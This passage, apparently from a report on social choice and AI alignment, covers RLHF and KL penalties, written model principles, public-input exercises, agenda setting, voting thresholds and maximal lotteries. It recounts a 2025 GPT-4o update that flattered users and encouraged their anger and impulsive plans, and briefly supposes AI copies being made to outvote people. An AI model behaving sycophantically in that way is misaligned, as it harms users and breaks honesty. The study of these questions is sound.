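| Mistral before RLHF | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well, but training the language models on those rewards did not bring them closer to those priorities. If this is typical, much of what raters express is lost in the last stage of training. The test may exaggerate the loss, however, because RLHF trains a model to write answers, whereas the researchers asked it to choose between two. When the principles agreed, Llama picked the wrong answer in HH-RLHF about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance and suggests that the question format was part of the problem.

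### The starting model

A KL penalty could also explain why a trained model keeps its old priorities. It ties the model to its starting point, so raters' preferences adjust the starting model's habits instead of replacing them. For two answers whose scores fit the raters' choices exactly, the formula for the trained model implies that

final odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model gives answer y nine times as often as answer z, but raters prefer z by three to one. With β = 1, the trained model still gives y three times as often as z. With β = 0.1, it gives z more than 6,000 times as often as y. Whoever sets β therefore decides how large a majority of raters it takes to change which answer the model gives more often. If the starting model never gives an answer, the trained model never will either, whatever the raters think of it.

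The developer chooses both β and the starting model. Several recipes from 2026 drop the penalty, which removes this tie, but training can still only reward answers that the model produces.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, measured how far post-training as a whole can move a model's priorities. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer intends. Park had Llama 3.1 8B rank five groups of stakeholders in eight business decisions, 50 times per decision, both before and after this stage. Shareholders came first in 69% of rankings before post-training and 28% after, while customers rose from 8% to 42%. The weights on the five groups became only slightly more equal, with their total deviation from equal weights falling from 0.316 to 0.300.

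Park also gave the models 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is still legal but rising. The original model favoured the option closer to developers' stated principles in 10 of them, and the trained model did so in 19. Park then added pressure to those cases, such as a warning of imminent bankruptcy. The original model switched away from the principled option in 67% of the cases where it had first favoured it, compared with 9% for the trained model.

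Businesses that build on a model inherit these priorities and can do little to change them with prompts. Park represents the limit on prompting as a maximum KL divergence from the model's usual behaviour. A model that recommends one option 90% of the time needs a divergence of at least 0.51 to reach an even split. The minimum rises to 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%.

The shifts in Park's experiments are large, but the comparison before and after training covers only one small model. It also can't separate the effects of the developer's decisions from those of the raters' preferences, since most people may well want customers to come before shareholders.

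### Written principles

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency. OpenAI writes this document and sets the limits within which other developers and users can direct its models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models and plays a central part in training them. Outside reviewers gave feedback on it, and its listed authors include several Claude models.

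Whoever writes the list of principles can influence the model through how often each idea appears. In Anthropic's original description of constitutional AI, the model drew one principle at random each time it compared two answers. An idea that appeared in six principles would therefore be applied about six times as often as an idea in only one. Near-copies of an answer affect a reward model in a similar way.

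#### A constitution written by the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to let the public choose a model's principles. They recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, and excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI. They wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements they judged nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, leaving 275.

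To combine the votes, they sorted participants into two groups with similar opinions. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. This formula gives the smaller group much more protection than a majority vote would, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. If one group is twice the size of the other, a statement backed by everyone in the larger group and 65% of the smaller has 88% support overall but scores only 0.65. A statement backed by 86% of each group scores 0.74, despite having slightly less support overall. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

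The researchers, not the participants, chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They also merged similar statements so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight, and reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between answers.

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did as well as the other in mathematics and language understanding. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and harmless. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real,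 while the other model refused to answer.

Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. This is some evidence against the premise that people disagree deeply about AI behaviour. But participants voted on each principle separately, so even approving all of them would leave the model to resolve conflicts between them. The 21 principles that Buyl and colleagues found to conflict in 15–20% of pairs came from the opening statements in this exercise.

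#### Public rankings of answers

In its exercise, OpenAI asked people about particular answers, which makes such conflicts easier to see. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because the best response was debatable. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to cover a realistic range of opinion.

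A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80% figure depends on how the reasoning model interpreted the Spec. The model had learned from data on human preferences, so it may have leaned towards interpretations that people like.

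Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. They also considered risks that individual rankings could not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with one another to future research, so the exercise did not test how to combine conflicting preferences.

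A much larger survey followed in November and December 2025, but its headline questions were broader. Anthropic (2026) reported the hopes and fears of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% of whom feared that people would lose their jobs to AI. Such answers may influence a company's priorities, but they don't show which of two behaviours people would prefer. OpenAI says it is investing in collective alignment to collect public feedback.

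### The decision to release

The developer also decides when a model is ready to release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Three days after the rollout finished, the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

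The ratings reflected what users actually liked, and changing their weight probably helped produce a model that OpenAI did not want. The company has not published the weights, and it changed several other things at the same time, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. So the episode shows that the weighting can matter, but not how much of the change in the model's behavior it caused.

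Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of people using the existing model. This was the closest thing to a vote between the two models, and the new one did well. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' responses. Those responses were never binding, and they now carry less weight. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI committed to blocking future releases over doubts like the testers', even when users' responses look good.

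### When the owner and the public filter in turn

Users also influence later models through the outputs they share and keep, which can end up in training data. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse what happens when this continues indefinitely. Their model has two parties, an Owner and a Public, each with a fixed score for every possible output. Each round has three steps:

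1. The Owner takes a pool of the current model's outputs and selects from it, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to get through.
2. The next model learns to reproduce the Owner's selection.
3. The Public selects in the same way from the new model's outputs, using its own scores, and its selection joins the data for later rounds.

If the Owner and the Public share any favourite outputs, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, only the Owner's favourites survive, and the Public can at most choose among them. In both cases, the surviving outputs keep the relative frequencies they had in the starting model.

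Suppose the Owner scores three outputs at 2, 1.5 and 0, and the Public scores them at 0, 1.5 and 2. The model eventually produces only the first output. Because the Owner has only one favourite, the Public has nothing left to choose between, and the second output, a compromise that both parties like fairly well, disappears.

The Owner dominates because the next model learns directly from the Owner's selection. Falahati and colleagues attribute the Owner's power to moving first, but that matters less. If the next model learned only from what the Public kept, each round would apply both filters. With large pools, the compromise output, which has the highest combined score, would then win regardless of who filtered first.

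The researchers also prove that when the two parties' favourites differ, no process of this kind can preserve outputs that only one party likes best, give both parties equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting model. They present this as a choice about which goal to give up, but their other results already rule out the first goal, because outputs that only the Public likes best always die out.

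The theory assumes that each model reproduces its training data perfectly and that filtered outputs gradually come to far outnumber the original data. A developer who keeps adding new human writing would violate the second assumption and could preserve more variety.

### How far the developer resembles an agenda setter

A developer who repeatedly retrains a model resembles an agenda setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote. The developer studies how people respond to the current model and then picks the prompts, answers and raters for the next round. But the raters' choices between answers are data for the developer to use, and raters seldom have a binding vote on whether the new model should replace the old one.

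Without that vote, a developer can have more power than the theory gives an agenda setter. The setter who wanted (−6, −6) could lead Ana, Ben and Chloe from (2, 2) only as far as about (−2, −2), because no majority would approve anything closer to the setter's ideal point. A developer with the same ideal point could train the model straight towards it. The theorem on real-time agendas shows how a setter can get a majority to approve almost anything in three or more dimensions, but this developer doesn't need majority approval.

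The developer has less control than a committee in another respect. A committee gets exactly the option it approves, but training can produce something nobody proposed, as the GPT-4o update did.

### Law, customers and competition

Developers do answer to people outside the company. Park says they keep tight control over their models because of legal liability, regulation and reputational risk. Customers can also leave, which gives each of them a limited veto. If a rival's model is 3 units from Ana's ideal point, a developer that moves its own model more than 3 units from that point risks losing her.

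This veto is only as useful as the alternatives. Park also tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the business dilemmas. When the welfare of third parties was at stake, pressure reversed GPT's recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude's in 11%, so a customer who cares about this has a choice. Neither model changed its recommendation on physical safety or honesty. Buyl and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally had similar priorities, with support for democracy and human rights near the top. Competition can also push developers to give users what they enjoy, which the GPT-4o episode suggests is not always good for users.

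People who are not customers of an AI system cannot reject it by switching to another supplier. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes the people an AI system acts for, such as its users and developers, from the people it affects. In predictive policing, the communities most affected by the system have the least opportunity to correct it.

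Outside assessors are a newer check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They may find that a model does not behave as OpenAI intends, but that would not settle whose preferences OpenAI should take into account.

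### Manipulation by designers and raters

Anyone who builds a system to follow society's values has to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) argues that each decision is an opportunity for manipulation, because several defensible options usually exist. A designer can work out which option gives the result they want and then offer the ethical argument for it.

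The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows how wide the choice of resting point can be, even when no one lies about anybody's preferences. As described earlier, counting Ben twice or replacing the mean with the geometric median changes the resting point. Leaving Chloe out, perhaps because she doesn't use the product, would move the mean from (2.67, 2) to (4, 0).

Outsiders can also manipulate the result by hacking the system, deceiving its designers, or changing the society whose values it measures. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone who holds rival views, so a system that follows the values of the living adopts the killer's values. If AI systems had a say, someone could make enough copies of them to outvote everyone else. Other ways of changing people's values, such as moral argument, are a normal part of a healthy society.

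Raters can also manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. Baum cites Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed in the 1970s that voting rules cannot avoid rewarding this under common conditions. Paid raters, however, may be more tempted to conform. If a developer selects people for agreeing with its staff, a rater who wants to keep the job has a reason to give the answers they think the staff would give. Such misreporting makes people's opinions look more uniform in the data than they are.

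Organised groups have more to gain when they know the rule for combining preferences. In Anthropic's public exercise, a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each of the two groups, even if the other group supported it unanimously. If the smaller group contained a third of the participants, a bloc within it making up just over 9% of all participants could have blocked any statement. The bloc would have had this power because the formula protects minorities.

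Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard for telling good manipulation from bad. They cannot get this standard by asking what society values, because the answer depends on whose views they count and how they combine them.

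## Rules that can restore stability

A group without a core can still have a stable outcome if its rules keep any proposal that would beat it from coming to a vote. Kenneth Shepsle named such an outcome a *structure-induced equilibrium* in 1979. He examined legislatures' committees, the jurisdictions that determine which subjects each committee handles, and the rules on how the whole legislature may amend a committee's proposal. Most voting theorists had left these details out. In *Estudiando las instituciones* (2007), the Spanish translation of a 1989 article, Shepsle recalls finding it inconceivable that politicians would argue endlessly over procedure if it were trivial.

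### One issue at a time

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must vote on refusal and bluntness separately. Their ideal levels of refusal are 0, 8 and 0, and their ideal levels of bluntness are 0, 0 and 6, so the median is 0 on both axes. The group ends up at (0,0), Ana's ideal point, where no change to a single axis can win a majority.

Ben and Chloe both prefer (1,1), which is 7.07 units from Ben instead of 8, and 5.10 from Chloe instead of 6. They would win a direct vote, but the rule keeps (1,1) off the agenda because moving there would change both axes at once.

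They could try to get there by trading votes. Chloe would help Ben move the model to (1,0), and Ben would then help Chloe move it to (1,1). But at (1,0) the model is 7 units from Ben, and moving to (1,1) would take it slightly farther away, so Ben would do better to break the promise. If Chloe expects this, she has no reason to cooperate. Shepsle and Weingast argued that vote trading cannot explain the stability of Congress, because nobody can enforce such bargains.

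Separate votes also remove the incentive to lie, if the axes are fixed and preferences are Euclidean. Ben cannot change the result on refusal, because the other two both want 0. He could change the result on bluntness, but only by raising it above the level he wants. In general, a false report on any axis can only push the median away from the liar's ideal.

The order of the votes doesn't matter here, because each person wants the same level of refusal no matter how blunt the model is. Someone who would accept more refusal only from a gentle model would have to guess the result of the vote on bluntness to vote on refusal.

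### Who defines the issues

The outcome depends on how the group divides its decision into issues. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, illustrate this with a university department hiring a colleague. Its members could vote on seniority and then on whether to hire a theorist or an empiricist. Or they could vote on the candidate's ideology and then on whether they should study big questions or applied problems. If one pair of issues is roughly the other pair turned by 45 degrees, both describe the candidates equally well, but who gets hired may depend on which pair the department votes on.

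Suppose one axis runs along the line from Ben to Chloe and the other runs at right angles to it. The first axis trades refusal against bluntness, and Ana is in the middle. The second measures how far the model moves from what Ana wants towards that line, and Ben and Chloe agree on it, so they outvote her. The group ends up at (2.88, 3.84). The table shows the results for four ways of drawing the axes.

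| Axes turned by | Outcome | Distance to Ana | Distance to Ben | Distance to Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0, 0) | 0 | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| 45° | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 5.83 | 4.24 |
| 53° | (2.88, 3.84) | 4.80 | 6.40 | 3.60 |
| 75° | (0.54, 2) | 2.07 | 7.73 | 4.04 |

Each outcome is stable under its own axes, so whoever defines the issues selects the stable point.

That person's choice is limited, however. Feld and Grofman prove that with d axes at right angles to one another, the outcome lies within √d yolk radii of the yolk's centre. For Ana, Ben and Chloe the limit is 2.83 units, and (0,0) is exactly that far from the centre. For the group of five with Elif at (8,7), the limit is only about 0.27 units, so the choice of axes would hardly matter. Feld and Grofman recommend the method partly because of this limit and partly because it finds a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. They also observe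 that when there is none, people probably won't notice that a majority would prefer something else.

With three or more issues, the method can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. Suppose a model could add citations, warnings or follow-up questions to its answers, each to a degree between 0 and 1. One person wants only citations, another only warnings and another only follow-up questions. Every feature loses by two votes to one, so the model adds none of them and is 1 unit from each person's ideal. Adding each feature to a degree of one-third would bring it within 0.82 units of each ideal. A developer that has the public vote on each principle separately could miss such a compromise, however many people take part.

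### Committees and gatekeepers

A committee has *gatekeeping* power if the group cannot vote on a subject until the committee brings it forward. Suppose Ben is the only member of a committee on refusal, and the whole group can amend any proposal he brings forward. The group would then choose a refusal level of 0, so Ben brings a proposal only if he prefers 0 to the current level. His ideal level is 8, so he brings none when the current level is anywhere from 0 to 16.

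This rule creates stability, but it has a serious drawback because it can block a change that everyone wants. If the current level is 12, all three people want less refusal, but Ben keeps the subject closed because opening it would leave him 8 units from his ideal instead of 4. If the group had to accept or reject his proposal without amending it, Ben could safely propose his ideal of 8, and Ana and Chloe would accept because they prefer 8 to 12. A ban on amendments can therefore make a committee more willing to act, but it also gives the committee more influence over the result.

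Many legislatures also have a *germaneness rule*, which bans amendments on unrelated subjects. Without this rule, Chloe could add more bluntness to a proposal about refusal, which would put (1,1) back on the agenda. According to Feld and Grofman, having committees with separate jurisdictions and a germaneness rule is roughly equivalent to voting on one issue at a time.

### Larger majorities

A group can also leave the agenda open and require more votes for a change. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that a core always exists if the required share of votes is greater than d/(d + 1), where d is the number of dimensions. Miller explains the two-dimensional case by counting ideal points outside the sides of a triangle. The same counting works in a slightly different form, for people with Euclidean preferences:

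1. Take any straight line with enough ideal points on it or on one side of it to win a vote. If the model is on the other side, moving it straight to the line helps all of those people, so its current position loses. A point is therefore unbeaten if it lies on the winning side of every such line.
2. If a change needs more than two-thirds of the votes, each winning side leaves out less than a third of the people. Any three winning sides together leave out less than the whole group, so at least one person's ideal point lies in all three.
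3. A theorem by the mathematician Eduard Helly then applies. If every three of these regions have a point in common, all of them do, and that point is unbeaten.

In d dimensions, Helly's theorem requires every d + 1 regions to have a point in common, which is guaranteed if each region leaves out less than 1/(d + 1) of the group.

| Dimensions | Required share must exceed | Votes needed out of 100 |
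|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 67 |
| 3 | 75% | 76 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 91 |
| 99 | 99% | 100 |

In two dimensions, requiring exactly two-thirds of the votes for a change does not guarantee a core. Ana, Ben and Chloe need two out of three votes, and they have no core.

These thresholds are high enough for the worst possible arrangement of ideal points, but most arrangements need far lower ones. Miller looked at 435 ideal points in a plane, for which a simple majority is 218 votes and Greenberg's guarantee requires 291. A core existed once a change needed 230 votes, both when the points formed one broad group and when they formed two nearly equal clusters.

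Requiring a larger majority may reduce a group's flexibility only slightly, as in the group of five. With Elif at (8,7), every point loses to some other point in a simple majority vote. If a change needs four votes out of five, the unbeaten points form a line segment from (4,3) to about (3.69, 3.23), less than 0.4 units long. The rule restores stability, and the group still has to settle close to the middle.

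### When opinion is concentrated

In ten dimensions, Greenberg's guarantee requires near-unanimity, which few groups could reach on anything controversial. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that a 64% majority can be enough in any number of dimensions if opinion is suitably concentrated. No alternative can then beat the mean of everyone's ideal points.

Their result covers large populations whose ideal points have a *log-concave* distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave. Roughly, the density has a single hill and no heavy tails, though it doesn't have to be symmetric. Bell-shaped distributions qualify, as do uniform distributions over any convex shape.

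Any line through the mean of a log-concave population has at least 1/e of the people, or 36.8%, on each side. In more dimensions, the same is true of a plane or its equivalent. The people who prefer some other option to the mean all lie beyond the line halfway between the two points, so they make up at most 63.2% of the population. A rule that requires a 64% majority therefore prevents any other option from defeating the mean.

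For example, suppose a large population's ideal points are spread evenly over the triangle with Ana, Ben and Chloe at its corners. The mean is (2.67, 2). If we draw a line through the mean parallel to one side, five-ninths of the triangle lies between the line and that side, so a small step toward that side wins almost 55.6% of the votes. The mean would therefore lose under simple majority rule, but not if a change needed 56% of the votes.

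If the same population instead formed three equal camps at the corners, any two camps would have 66.7% of the votes. Whatever the starting point, some pair would agree to move away from it, so a 64% rule would not produce a core. Caplin and Nalebuff's result is therefore least useful when people's preferences cluster into separate camps.

The 64% rule also does not bring a group to the mean. In the evenly filled triangle, many points around the mean are unbeaten too, so a group that starts at one of them stays there.

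### Vetoes and the starting point

Under unanimity, Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a veto, and the starting point matters most. Every point in their triangle is unbeaten, so a model that starts at Ben's ideal point stays there, even though Ana and Chloe would both prefer (2,2). A model that starts at Ana's ideal point also stays there. If the model starts outside the triangle, the group can improve it, but the starting point still limits where it can end up. For example, Ben would veto any move from (8,6) to Ana's ideal point, because (8,6) is 6 units from his ideal point and Ana's is 8 units from it.

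Suppose instead that only Ana has a veto, so a change needs her vote and one other. Ana and Ben can both do better than any point that is not on the line between their ideal points, and the same is true of Ana and Chloe. The two lines meet only at Ana's ideal point, so that is the only point in the core.

If everyone votes sincerely, Ana and Ben can move the model from (2,2) to (2,0), and Ana and Chloe can then move it to (0,0). Ben and Chloe both end up worse off than at the start. If Ben also had a veto, the core would be the whole line between him and Ana.

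Miller points out that requiring two separate bodies to approve a change has an effect similar to requiring a larger majority. In one dimension, if the median member of one body wants a refusal level of 3 and the median member of the other wants 6, no alternative to any level in between can win approval from both bodies. The same would apply to a company that needed the consent of both its staff and a public panel.

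Miller considers a small core the best outcome, ideally a single point. If there is no core, some group always wants to overturn the result and has the power to do it. But when the core is very large, the result hardly responds to people changing their minds.

### What these rules would mean for an AI developer

AI developers already use weak forms of some of these rules. In Anthropic's public exercise, participants voted on each principle separately, and each had to pass a high cut-off. Some training recipes use a KL penalty to limit how far training moves a model. But OpenAI and Anthropic still write the documents that guide their main models, so none of this gives the public a binding vote. Binding public votes on principles, fixed thresholds for amendments and public vetoes would be much stronger.

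#### Separate votes on principles

If the public voted on principles separately, whoever drafted the statements would define the issues. A statement such as "refuse risky requests, and do so bluntly" combines two choices that could be voted on separately. Letting participants submit their own statements, as Anthropic did, spreads this power more widely. A developer could also put the same decision to a vote under several sets of issues and compare the results, which would show the public how much the outcome depended on the drafting.

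#### Thresholds for amendments

A high threshold for amendments protects whatever is already in the document. Suppose that changing a developer's list of principles requires two-thirds of the votes. A principle with 45% support stays if the developer's first draft includes it, because only 55% want to remove it, while one with 60% support stays out if the draft omits it. So even if the public votes on every amendment, the developer's draft could settle most of the contested questions.

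The developer could reduce this advantage by using one rule to adopt the first list and another to amend it. It could also let each principle expire after a fixed period unless voters renewed it, though a high threshold for renewal would favour the principle's opponents.

Choosing the threshold is also difficult because nobody knows how many dimensions the disagreement has. If there are ten, Greenberg's guarantee requires a 91% majority. If opinion has a single peak, Caplin and Nalebuff's result allows 64%. The survey of five countries described earlier found a single central peak, which is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen its two axes in advance.

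#### Limits on each update

Limiting how far each update can move the model does not create a core. From (2,2), two of Ana, Ben and Chloe can always find a tiny step they both like, and such steps can add up to a change that leaves all three worse off, as the earlier example with longer answers showed.

If the cap limits the distance from the latest version, the model can keep drifting indefinitely. If it instead limits the distance from a fixed reference model to 1 unit, nobody can end up more than 1 unit farther from their ideal than they were at the reference. Majorities could still cycle inside that limit, but the stakes would be much lower. However, whoever chooses the reference model has a lasting influence.

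A very tight cap can also stop almost all change. If an update can move the model only 0.1 units and people reject anything that improves their position by less than 0.1 units, almost no proposal passes, even when the model is far from what everyone wants.

### Disagreement about the rules

Someone has to choose the rules, and the same disagreements can reappear in that choice. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, described institutions as "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". If people can foresee which outcome a rule will produce, they will judge the rule by that outcome. A majority that dislikes the outcome then has a reason to change the rule.

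Ana, Ben and Chloe could not settle on a set of axes by majority vote. Ana and Ben prefer the outcome from axes turned by 45 degrees to the one from 53 degrees. Ben and Chloe prefer 53 degrees to 75, and Ana and Chloe prefer 75 degrees to 45. Majority votes on these rules therefore cycle, as votes on the outcomes did. Feld and Grofman report that choices among axes cycle this way for three voters without a core, and conjecture that the same is true for larger groups.

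Shepsle and Weingast replied that they would still expect rules to change more slowly than ordinary decisions. Changing a rule often takes more than a simple majority. Challenging the people in control is risky because they can punish a failed attempt, whereas nobody is punished for making a proposal in McKelvey's model. Groups also often have a clear fallback if they can't agree on new rules, so new rules have to beat that fallback.

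Uncertainty may help too. Shepsle compares an institution to the rules that children agree on before a game in a park. They know something about the players and the ground but not how the game will go, so they can accept rules that will sometimes count against them. Once the game is under way, those who are losing may want to change the rules. An institution is fully robust only if no group with the power to change it would want to, whatever happens. Shepsle suspects that virtually no institution meets this standard. Under a weaker standard, an institution can change and still be robust if the change follows a procedure that was part of the original agreement, such as a constitutional amendment.

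Even that procedure may not hold. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle, 2016) argues that a self-governing group cannot bind itself to its own rules. Ending debate on a change to the US Senate's rules required two-thirds of the senators voting, and the rules stated that they carried over from one Congress to the next. Shepsle describes how a simple majority could get around both provisions. At the start of a new Congress, the majority leader would declare that the Senate was a new body and had to adopt its rules afresh. The minority would object, and a simple majority would overrule the objection and then pass the new rules.

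The Senate's history supports both sides. Rules can outlast many majorities that would like to change them, but they last partly because majorities choose to respect them. In 1806 the Senate removed, perhaps by accident, the procedure that would have let a simple majority end a debate. Until 1917, ending one took unanimous consent. From 1949, reformers tried to change the rules at the start of almost every Congress, but supermajority requirements defeated them for about 25 years.

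An AI company faces a simpler version of this commitment problem. It could promise to amend its principles only with two-thirds of a public vote, but it could also withdraw that promise. The threshold would bind the company only if someone else could enforce it, for example through a contract or a law.

### Rules that cannot vote themselves out

Some voting rules might need no outside enforcement because they would survive a vote to replace them. Gafni (2025) calls such rules *self-maintaining* in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*. The paper is about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which govern blockchain systems through votes that software counts and carries out. Members of a DAO can vote to change the voting rule, and whether the change passes is determined under the current rule.

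In Gafni's basic model, a group of at least three people faces a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each person is equally likely to favour or oppose any motion, independently of the others, and cares only about how often they get their way. When voting on a rule change, they compare the current rule with the proposed one, ignore any changes that might follow, and may vote either way if indifferent.

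Under these assumptions, Gafni proves that every voting rule except three kinds can be voted out, and that a series of such changes can end in dictatorship. The exceptions are dictatorship itself, a rule that rejects every motion, and a rule that always does the opposite of what one person votes for. Gafni regards the last as in effect a dictatorship, because that person can get their way by voting against their own wishes.

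Majority rule can turn into dictatorship in two steps. Under simple majority rule, Ana, Ben and Chloe each get their way 75% of the time. Suppose someone proposes that any motion should pass if either Ana or Ben supports it. Ana and Ben would still get their way 75% of the time, but Chloe would get hers only 50% of the time. Ana and Ben are indifferent between the two rules, so they may vote for the new one. If they do, it passes by two votes to one. Ana can then propose that she alone should decide, and her own vote is enough to pass it.

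The path depends on Ana and Ben voting for a change that gains them nothing. If indifferent people always vote to keep the current rule, majority rule among three people is self-maintaining. So is a rule under which two particular people must both agree to any motion.

But that assumption doesn't protect majority rule in larger groups. With five people, each gets their way 68.75% of the time. Three of them could raise that to 75% for themselves by excluding the other two from future votes, and their three votes are enough to pass the change.

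A rule that requires unanimity to pass a motion can be repealed too. In Gafni's model with three people, each person gets their way 62.5% of the time under unanimity and 75% under majority rule, so all three would vote to abandon unanimity. Gafni points to the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, which required all 13 states to consent to any amendment. The constitution that replaced them needed ratification by only nine.

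Earlier research gives a more hopeful answer under narrower assumptions. According to Gafni, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson considered only rules that count everyone's vote equally. They found that when the same rule governs both ordinary decisions and its own replacement, simple majority rule is the only stable one. They also allowed a group to set a separate, higher threshold for changing the rule. Gafni leaves out this option, partly because ordinary votes can change who holds power without formally amending anything.

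Semih Koray asked whether a rule for choosing among several options would choose itself over other rules. When there are at least three options, only dictatorships always choose themselves while also treating all options alike and respecting unanimity. Gafni objects that treating all options alike is not a natural requirement for a constitution, since a group may reasonably favour its current rules over a proposed change.

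People may also share power because they want good decisions. In an extension of the model, Gafni assumes that each person gains partly from belonging to the ruling group and partly from the group making correct decisions. A larger group is more likely to be right, so a large committee can be stable. If each member is right 60% of the time and 60% of the benefit comes from holding power, a committee of 217 is stable, but so are a dictatorship and a very small ruling group. The group's starting point can determine which of these it ends up with. The stable committee shrinks as holding power becomes more valuable or as individuals become better judges, and Gafni suggests that AI could shrink it by helping individuals decide.

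Gafni also cites evidence that in four large DAOs, the three or four biggest holders of voting tokens could together decide almost every vote. This concentration fits the theory but does not test it, because tokens can also become concentrated through ordinary buying and selling.

A developer that decides alone already uses one of the rules that Gafni finds stable. It always gets its way, so in the basic model it would never vote to share control. It would need a motive from outside the model to do so, such as legal pressure, customers' trust or a belief that other people would improve its decisions.

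## Random choice or several models instead of one target

The rules in the previous section keep the target at one point by blocking some proposals or requiring larger majorities. A developer could instead give up on a single target, either by having the model choose at random among several behaviours or by offering several models and letting people pick.

### The maximal lottery

Suppose two players each secretly name an option, and the group votes between the two options. The winner gains the *margin*, which is the share of people who prefer the winning option minus the share who prefer the other, and the loser loses the same amount. With P, Q and R, this game works like rock, paper, scissors. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other by a margin of one-third, so a player who always names the same option loses to an opponent who notices. A player who chooses at random, with an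 equal chance of naming each option, breaks even on average whatever the opponent does.

That random choice is a *maximal lottery*, because no other option or random choice beats it on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that one exists for any finite list of options. In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the theorem guarantees a value, which is an average payoff that one player can secure and the other can keep them from exceeding. Both players here have the same options and the same margins, so neither has an advantage and the value is zero. Some lottery therefore does at least as well as every rival on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it a 100% chance.

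The lottery is stable only before the draw. If the draw produces P, Ben and Chloe would both rather have R.

The probabilities can also look odd when the camps differ in size. Suppose 45% of a large population rank the options as Ana does, 30% as Ben does and 25% as Chloe does. The cycle remains, and each option's probability equals the margin between the other two, so P gets 50%, Q gets 10% and R gets 40%. R is the favourite of the smallest camp, but the lottery picks it four times as often as Q because it is the only option that beats P.

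### Copies and new options

An exact copy of P would share P's probability and leave Q's and R's unchanged. The slightly worse copy that made a reward model rank P first doesn't affect the lottery either. Everyone prefers P to that copy, so the copy gets no probability and P, Q and R keep a third each.

Halpern and colleagues point out that other near-copies do change the lottery, however close they are. For example, a copy of P at (0, 1.99) is very slightly gentler. Ana and Ben prefer it to P, so it takes P's entire share. This hardly matters because the two behaviours are almost the same. But if someone is nearly indifferent between an option and one of its rivals, they may vote differently when a near-copy is compared with that rival, which can change the probabilities of quite different behaviours.

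A new option changes the lottery if it beats the lottery, and has no effect otherwise. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, blue wins with or without green. The compromise (2,2) beats Q and R and loses only to P, so it wins 56% of the votes on average against the lottery over P, Q and R. Adding it removes Q from the lottery, which then gives P, R and (2,2) a one-third chance each.

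### Nash learning from human feedback

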